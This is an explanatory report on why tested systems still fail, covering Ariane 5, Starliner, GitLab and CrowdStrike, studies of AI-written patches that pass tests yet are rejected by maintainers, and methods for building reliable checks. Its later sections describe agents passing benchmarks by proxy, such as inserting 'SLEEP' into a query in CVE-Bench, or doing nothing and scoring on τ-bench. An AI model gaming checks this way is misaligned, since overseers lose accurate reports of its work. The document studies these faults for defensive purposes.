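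This kind of grading brings back the uncertainty of human judgement. In a comparison with software engineers, three candidate graders agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. Heiner and colleagues eventually used a different model, so the figure is only a rough guide to the reliability of their grader. Small errors also add up across the roughly six serious criteria per task, as they do in a check with 20 steps. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that an agent had met, and its errors were independent, an attempt that deserved to pass would pass only 74% of the time.

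## Why did systems that had passed their checks fail in use?

After a failure, investigators can compare what engineers tested with the conditions the system faced in use. Four well-documented failures involved a rocket, a spacecraft, a website's backups and a security product. An independent board investigated the rocket failure. GitLab investigated the failure of its own website's backups, and CrowdStrike investigated that of its own security product. Most public detail about the spacecraft comes from Boeing, which built it, and NASA, its customer.

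### Ariane 5: guidance units tested without the flight path

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. They were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

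Part of their software aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no need of it, but the project kept it for the sake of having common software. The failure then went as follows:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A value that depended on this velocity became too large for a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
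2. Converting the value to that format caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error. The backup unit stopped, and the active unit, which ran the same software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
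4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the forces of the air tore it apart.

The units had passed rigorous environmental tests, some of them harsher than Ariane 5 required. Engineers had also simulated many complete flights with real equipment, but with software imitating the two units. Nobody ran the real units through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification, so tests against the specification did not cover it.

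An earlier test plan had included the real units, fed with artificial signals. The project dropped the units from the plan in 1992, partly because they already counted as qualified and partly because the artificial signals were too imprecise for testing navigation. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought a less accurate test of the whole system would have been better than leaving the units out.

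There is strong evidence that a test would have exposed the failure, because engineers reproduced it after the accident by running the units' software with data from the actual flight. The board's 14 recommendations include switching off the alignment function after lift-off, putting trajectory data into specifications, and simulating complete flights with as much real equipment as possible.

The inquiry board into the Ariane 5 failure found an overflow error (SIAM News, *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*), but it added that the error alone did not destroy the rocket and that the decision to stop the processor was fatal. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits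 or a large margin made them safe.

### Starliner: a simulation that stopped too early

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first flight, in December 2019, had no crew. The capsule separated normally from its Atlas 5 rocket, then failed to fire the engines it needed to reach a stable orbit.

Starliner set its clock from the rocket's computer too early. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time only in the final part of the countdown, but Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* (2020) reports that the capsule had taken its time hours earlier. By the capsule's clock, the moment for the engine firing had long passed, so the software skipped it. A poor radio link delayed the controllers' command from the ground, and by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the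 station.

Boeing had tested the software in segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Its joint simulations with the rocket's operator ended when the capsule separated, before the engine firing about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, said that running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the fault. A test shorter than the full 25 hours would have been enough if it had continued past the boundary between the two segments.

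During the flight, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the software and found another fault. The capsule drops its service module before re-entry, but the module's controller lacked the correct map of its thrusters for flying alone, so the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Engineers had tested this step with an emulator (a simulated controller) because the real controller was in New Mexico for a thruster test, and the emulator had the wrong map. The real controller had since returned to the laboratory, so engineers could rerun the step on it, confirm the fault and send a correction before re-entry.

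The review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations, by NASA's final count. Of these, 21 concern testing and simulation, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). They include an end-to-end test before every flight, which should use as much flight hardware as possible, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020). SpaceNews reports that Boeing later held a five-day rehearsal for the second flight, running from 26 hours before launch to landing.

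Mulholland denied that his team took shortcuts, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the review found both organisational and technical problems at Boeing. Outsiders can't fully judge how these problems relate because, according to *NASA completes investigation on flawed Boeing Starliner capsule test flight*, NASA and Boeing did not publish the complete list of recommendations.

### GitLab: a backup that failed, and an email that nobody received

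On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for software projects, meant to empty the database directory on a secondary server but ran the command on the primary server. He stopped it after it had deleted about 300 GB. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what the company found when it looked for a backup.

GitLab had a job that was supposed to run `pg_dump` every 24 hours and upload the result to Amazon's storage service, but the storage was empty. GitLab's database was PostgreSQL 9.6, and the job used version 9.2 of `pg_dump`, which stops with an error when run on a database with a newer major version. GitLab's software chose the version by looking in the local database directory. The job ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the software defaulted to 9.2.

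This job detected its failure and sent an email about it, unlike the script in the second section, which lost the exit code of a failed dump. The receiving mail server rejected the email because it lacked the required authentication. The staff relied on the absence of failure messages as a proxy signal that the job was working, but they would also have seen no messages if the job had never started.

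Nobody had tested a restore from these backups, because nobody was responsible for it. Other parts of the system had also gone untested. A setting that allowed 8,000 database connections had caused no trouble for almost a year, but when engineers tried to restart the database that evening, the database would not start until they lowered the limit.

GitLab recovered from a different copy. Every day it took a snapshot of the live database's disk and loaded it into a test environment, and an engineer happened to have made an extra one about six hours before the deletion. The snapshots weren't meant for disaster recovery, and copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment had slow disks. But staff used them regularly, so they knew the copies loaded. GitLab lost the database changes made after the snapshot, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user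 accounts. The code was stored elsewhere and survived.

The planned repairs included monitoring the backups, testing restores automatically, taking snapshots every hour and giving somebody responsibility for the data.

GitLab's postmortem lists four backup methods, one of which, a snapshot, saved the data. Of the other three, the dumps had failed, and GitLab had never switched on one kind of disk snapshot for its database servers. Copying to the secondary server had stopped only that evening, under heavy load, and the engineers had then emptied the secondary to restart the copying. Engineering Playbook's *GitLab 2017* repeats the common claim that all five backup methods failed, and adds that copying to the secondary had been broken for days.

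### CrowdStrike: twenty inputs and twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon new rules for recognising attacks, and computers began to crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

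CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to code released in February. A definition file allowed rules of one type to examine 21 values, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing value, read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

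The faulty code had passed a good many checks:

- Automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in field 21.
- A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any possible value.
- Four earlier rules of this type worked on customers' machines in March and April. None of them used field 21 either.
- A validator examined the new rules before release. It compared them with the definition file, which promised 21 values, and not with the code that supplied 20.

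CrowdStrike's validator contained the same mistaken assumption as the rule it was checking. Loading the new rule into the actual program would have tested it without that assumption, but the company did this only for a sample rule when it introduced a new type of rule.

CrowdStrike's fuller analysis attributed the crash to a combination of the mismatch, the missing test of field 21 and the lack of a check that would have stopped the program from reading past the end of its list. Its first account, published five days after the crash and two weeks before the fuller analysis, had emphasised the validator, and TechTarget used its headline to blame a validation bug. CrowdStrike had tested the program extensively but the new rules very little, so it is also too simple to say that the company "didn't test" the update.

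CrowdStrike's remedies include comparing the two counts when it builds the program, checking the length of the list before reading it, testing every field with values other than a wildcard, and loading each new rule into the program before release. It also changed how it distributes rules.

### Releasing to a few machines first

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new program code in stages, first to its own computers and then to customers who volunteered. It did not release rules in stages, because they were supposed to respond quickly to new attacks.

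In a *staged release*, a team first sends a new version to a small share of machines, often called *canaries*, and measures things such as how often they crash, how many requests fail and how long responses take. If the figures stay within set limits for a set time, the team extends the release to a larger group and repeats the check. If they don't, an automatic process stops the release and returns the machines to the old version.

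Releasing an update to a small group of machines first can expose faults that no test before release would, because real machines have combinations of hardware, settings, data and other programs that nobody assembled in a laboratory. The team doesn't have to predict the fault. Counting crashed machines would have revealed CrowdStrike's error even if nobody suspected field 21. If the first group had been 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

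Catching a rarer fault takes a larger group of machines. If a fault affects a share *p* of machines, a group of *n* chosen at random has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one affected machine.

| Machines affected | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

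One affected machine may not be enough to raise an alarm. If one machine in a thousand crashes on an ordinary day, a group of 10,000 will have about ten crashes, and the number will often vary by about three. Nobody would notice one extra crash, but a hundred would be obvious. The first group may also differ from the rest. Volunteers tend to have newer computers, so a fault that occurs only on old ones will reach a later, larger group before anyone sees it.

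The measurements are also proxy signals. If a company watches only exit codes and running times, a new version of the nightly backup script that saves an empty database will look healthy and fast. A short trial also misses slow faults such as memory leaks.

A staged release also tests the new version on some users, who bear the first failures, usually without having agreed to it. Returning to the old version can't recover deleted records or recall a payment to the wrong company. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rules after 78 minutes, which protected machines that connected later, but many that had already received them were stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of machines to be online again. Slower releases also carry a security risk, because machines still waiting for a new rule remain open to the attack it detects. CrowdStrike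 now lets customers choose when and where they receive such updates, which leaves this trade-off partly to them.

### What a mathematical proof leaves out

Mathematical proof is the strongest check available before release. In *formal verification*, engineers write a precise specification and prove that a program meets it, and software checks every step of the proof. Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every input the specification allows. It still depends on assumptions about things outside the proof, such as the disk, the network and the specification itself.

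In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with formal proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine stops. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

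- Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the operating system and network. In one system, a crash while a server was replacing its saved snapshot could lose data.
- Three were in specifications that failed to demand what users would expect.
- Two were in the verification tools. One tool reported a successful proof after the program that checks proofs had crashed, much like the release gate in the second section that passed without running its checks.

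The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they had searched for them specifically. Such rules are hard to get right by testing, because faults may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order. The proofs appear to have ruled out the faults they were meant to rule out, and the remaining bugs were in places where ordinary tests could find them. The researchers built testing tools for those places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

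In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled them with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, 281 of them in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. The random programs exposed six bugs that made CompCert translate code wrongly, all in a part that the proof didn't yet cover. Two more bugs arose because the description of the processor didn't rule out instructions containing numbers too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert produced such instructions, but the next program in the chain rejected them, so neither bug led to a wrong result.

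CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. In early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which the researchers could find no wrong translations, even after they spent about six years of processor time testing it. This does not prove that it made none, but the researchers kept finding bugs in the optimising stages of the other compilers, and CompCert's proof covered its own optimising stages.

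A proof might have helped Ariane 5, depending on what the engineers assumed. To prove that the conversion could never fail, they would have had to state the largest value the variable could take, and someone might then have asked whether that limit held for the new rocket. But if they had used Ariane 4's range, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have been lost. Catching CrowdStrike's error would have taken less insight, because an attempt to prove that the program never reads past the end of a list would have failed whatever anyone believed about field 21.

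### How much four failures can show

Inquiry boards investigate failures, not successes, so the four cases are weaker evidence than they seem that engineers should test the complete system under real conditions before relying on it. Suppose 80 of 100 projects skip a full rehearsal, one project in ten fails, and rehearsals make no difference. About eight of the ten failed projects will still have skipped the rehearsal, so investigators will find it missing in most of the cases they examine.

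The better evidence comes from missing tests that engineers ran afterwards. The Ariane software failed again when they gave it the real trajectory, and Starliner's thruster fault appeared when they connected the real controller. Those tests would therefore have detected the faults, but we can't tell from this how many other tests, equally reasonable beforehand, would have found nothing. Digital Trends reports that Boeing's audit identified 49 gaps in its testing, which Mulholland stressed were not 49 errors. It was easy to see after the flight which gaps had mattered, but according to Mulholland, the team hadn't recognised beforehand how sensitive the mission was to the timer.

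A full test before use is also sometimes impossible. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all directions, so the Ariane board proposed feeding simulated signals into real units. GitLab, by contrast, could have tested a backup at any time by restoring it on a spare server.

Even a long rehearsal on the ground would have missed some of Starliner's problems. The capsule had trouble connecting to NASA's communications satellites 37 times during its first flight, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia, and NASA attributed the fault to radio interference. More seriously, propulsion faults on the first flight with astronauts, in 2024, extended a mission of 8 to 14 days to 93, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. Both earlier flights had also had thruster failures, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA's administrator, Jared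 Isaacman, said that earlier investigations had stopped short of the direct cause and had sometimes accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly. NASA and Boeing already had evidence of thruster problems from real flights, which was at least as good as any rehearsal could have provided, but they did not investigate it far enough.

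## Does work that passes the tests get accepted and used?

Accident reports show that thoroughly tested systems can fail, but they don't show how often ordinary work passes its tests but is still unwanted. Some researchers have studied this by showing such work to the people who would decide whether to accept it. Others have followed many developers and counted what they finished, what they released and how much of it people used.

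### Showing passing patches to maintainers

In a study from March 2026, METR asked four *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

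METR loaded each patch into a private copy of the project in its historical state and asked the maintainers to review the patch as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. For its main analysis, METR used only reviews of patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted all other patches as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as these reviewers' acceptance rate for good work and divides every score by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

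On average, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark's before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and that they never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw 34% would mean that 41% of the attempts were good, not 50%. The 68% is based on a sample of 47, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. At 54%, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

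### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false passes of the kind that the benchmark audits looked for. The tests weren't designed to check code quality.

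The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. From Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models.

Maintainers' pickiness about small details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. Even by this standard, the models' scores were about half their benchmark scores.

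Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. It is therefore only weak evidence that the benchmark is more reliable than suggested by OpenAI's audit, which found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 16.4% of the tasks.

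The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the benchmark's.

METR doesn't claim the models couldn't do better. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. Clearer instructions about a project's conventions might have prevented many rejections. The reviewers had no CI results, although METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. They were also judging old problems and might have recognised the merged solutions. Models released since Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

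### Harder tasks in an earlier study

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 larger tasks from two open-source projects. On average, the tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and judged that none could be merged as it was.

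However, only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the four were, so this result doesn't clearly conflict with the later one. METR also counted inadequate tests as a fault, which the maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore, and all four patches had that fault. Three of the four also had inadequate documentation, and one didn't work properly.

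A rejected patch can still be useful. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. That would save time if the developer spent less than the other two thirds writing instructions, waiting and reading the agent's code.

### What a merge says about the work

A maintainer's decision is itself a proxy signal. These maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged, and merging in everyday work depends on more than the code. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that, for both groups, the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether a request was merged. This could be because maintainers trust familiar contributors, but such contributors may also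 write better patches.

A merge may also involve little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI are closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

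Merge speed is equally hard to interpret, because developers may give agents easier tasks. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merge agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents studied attract more comments. The study suggests easier tasks as a reason why pull requests from OpenAI's Codex merged fastest.

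### Research that ran correctly and was rejected

Test suites can't settle whether some kinds of work are good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

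The agents did all the engineering. They repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce every result. Nine of 11 researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers who ran the study scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the weak negative results as findings.

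The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, so false passes were not the main problem here. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge, since it might have rejected any paper.

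The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Conference acceptance is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar failings. The study covered two questions and had no human researchers working under the same six-day limit, so it is early evidence about what these agents could do and doesn't measure how far they lag behind people.

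### Does AI save developers time?

METR's 2025 trial measured a later outcome, how long developers took to finish real work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Because the assignment was random, the trial is good evidence that the tools slowed these developers down, on code they knew well, in early 2025. According to the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), the developers thought AI had made them faster, so developers' own sense of their productivity is another unreliable signal.

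METR later suggested that its merge study makes the slowdown somewhat less surprising. Developers may have expected finished work from a tool that often produced patches needing repair, and so lost more time on the repairs than they saved.

In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a possible slowdown, but many developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. METR thinks the newer tools probably did speed developers up, but can't tell from its data by how much.

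*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier controlled trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. Isolated tasks avoid much of the work of fitting a change into a large existing project, which may explain part of the difference from METR's first result.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

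| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The company had made this count a target, which is a reason to distrust it under Goodhart's law. But the pull requests also grew larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The numbers of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, although He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones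 that AI had introduced.

AI may account for only part of the doubling. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplies output by 1.46. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so productive people may have used it more. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%. In newer repositories (a project's stored code and its history), adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

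The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But because the number of pull requests doubled, the average developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to between six and seven. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, and people were looking at a smaller share of the code.

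Review capacity did not keep up with the company's total number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company coped mainly by having automated reviewers do more of the reviewing. It was an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on spending, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

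### From lines of code to releases

More merged code doesn't necessarily mean more software for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside a developer, then agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

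The second column of the table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool, and the third shows the effect of autocomplete alone. The last column was calculated from a model described below.

| Stage | All tools | Autocomplete | Model for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | +228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | +36% | +30% |
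| Pull requests | 2.5 times | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | +10% | +9% |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and integrating. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

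(0.75*A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The numbers in the formula come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. The next stage can grow by at most 59%, however large *A* becomes, because somebody still has to check and combine the extra code. Agents can exceed these predictions because they also do some of the work at later stages, such as opening pull requests.

A good fit doesn't prove that human effort is the bottleneck. The researchers chose two parameters to match five figures, and they call the model highly stylised. AI tools may also write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the first two rows without giving teams more to release. And a team that releases monthly may put twice as much into each version, so a count of releases can miss real gains.

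The evidence that AI caused an increase is better for coding activity than for releases. Developers often adopt a new tool when they are starting a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues also measured commits after developers adopted two products that don't write code. The rise in commits faded to zero after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, and settled at 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages software. It settled at 109% after they adopted agents that work alongside the developer. Releases increased gradually and didn't jump when developers adopted the AI tools, so the cause of that increase is less clear.

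### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four online marketplaces. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Google's app store and the store for Chrome browser extensions also grew, but SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not. The total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces.

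In Apple's store, the share of new apps that found almost no audience, with fewer than ten ratings after three months, rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps weren't serving small groups of users better either, but that goes a little too far. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still reach ten ratings.

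Use may have stayed flat because the apps were poor, and their developers may not have done the testing and polishing that would attract users. Good apps could also have gone unnoticed among so many new ones, because people's time and attention are limited. It may also be too soon to tell, because a three-month count misses products that take a year to gain users, and the data include barely a year of apps from the period when agents were common.

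These marketplaces don't show what happens to software that companies write for their own use. If an agent adds a restore check to a company's nightly backup, the check may later save the company's data, but it won't appear in any app store's download counts.

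## How can one build a check whose verdict follows the outcome?

A company that adds a restore check to its nightly backup still has to find out whether the check is right. The check may be a program, or a model or person following instructions, and any of these can make mistakes. The company can find many of the mistakes by trying the check on cases where it already knows the answer, and can estimate how many remain by examining a random sample of the check's verdicts.

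### Describe the outcome before the work starts

For the backup, the description could read, "Last night's copy loads into an empty database on a new machine within two hours. Every table has the same rows as the source had when the dump began. Nothing else on either server has changed." A person or program can observe whether each statement is true. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking what should stay the same, as the description's last sentence does, as well as what should change.

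People who write the description after the work tend to describe what was built. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that tests generated alongside code can repeat the code's mistakes.

A check can easily end up testing a proxy instead of the outcome. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one technique, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark gave credit if the pause command, `SLEEP`, appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had carried it out. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, and Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

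It also helps to list the evidence available to the check. *Veritas* describes a system in which an agent writes verifiers for other agents' work. The system gives the agent such a list and tells it to trust the final state over anything said in a conversation. In one banking task, the worker had to record that it had verified a customer's identity. The researchers removed the recording step from a correct run. A verifier written without the list still accepted the run because the customer had mentioned her date of birth. The verifier written with the list looked for the record and rejected the run. If none of the evidence can show that a requirement was met, the agent writing the verifier must declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.

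### Try the check on cases with known answers

Five kinds of case cover most of what can go wrong. For the restore check, they could be:

| Known case | Example | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched starting state | Only the previous night's file exists | Fail |
| Worker that does nothing | The script prints "Backup finished" and copies nothing | Fail |
| Reference solution | A copy that an operator has already restored and inspected | Pass |
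| Different correct solution | The same data, saved by another tool with the tables in another order | Pass |
| Near miss | The reference copy without yesterday's last order, or with one price changed | Fail |

Testing a check with an agent that returns nothing exposed a serious fault in the airline tasks of τ-bench. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse, so the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. For such tasks, a check also has to examine something besides the database, such as whether the agent told the customer why it refused.

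*Veritas* tried similar cases on 146 airline and banking tasks from the later τ²-bench. On 23 tasks, a run that did nothing still earned full marks. On 33 others, the benchmark's check rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, a correct run with a step removed or one value changed. It caught about half of the near misses on those 33 tasks. The check gave the right verdict on every known case for 89 of the 146 tasks.

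Somebody has to confirm that each near miss is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the same researchers cut or corrupted reference solutions to make 133 variants, and the official tests accepted 44. After inspecting those 44, they decided that 10 were false passes and that 34 still met every requirement, for example because the cut had removed only a printed message.

The set of cases needs a test too, and *Veritas* borrows the idea of mutation testing for this. If deleting one condition from the check doesn't change the verdict on any known case, the cases don't test that condition. Running everything three times also exposes flaky checks.

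A check can also stop working after it has passed all these trials. OSWorld tests agents on live websites, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke when the sites changed their layout or addresses. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. The benchmark's maintainers would have noticed the problem if they had regularly rerun a reference solution, because it would have started to fail.

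A check that works on known cases may still fail on real work. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues built 65 imitation websites where agents practise tasks such as searching and booking. They tested two graders, one written in code and one a language model, on 183 human demonstrations, the same demonstrations cut off before the last required step, and 183 empty sessions. They then had people audit 120 attempts by real agents.

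| Grader | Correct on 549 known cases | Correct on real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| Language model | 98.2% | 92.2% |

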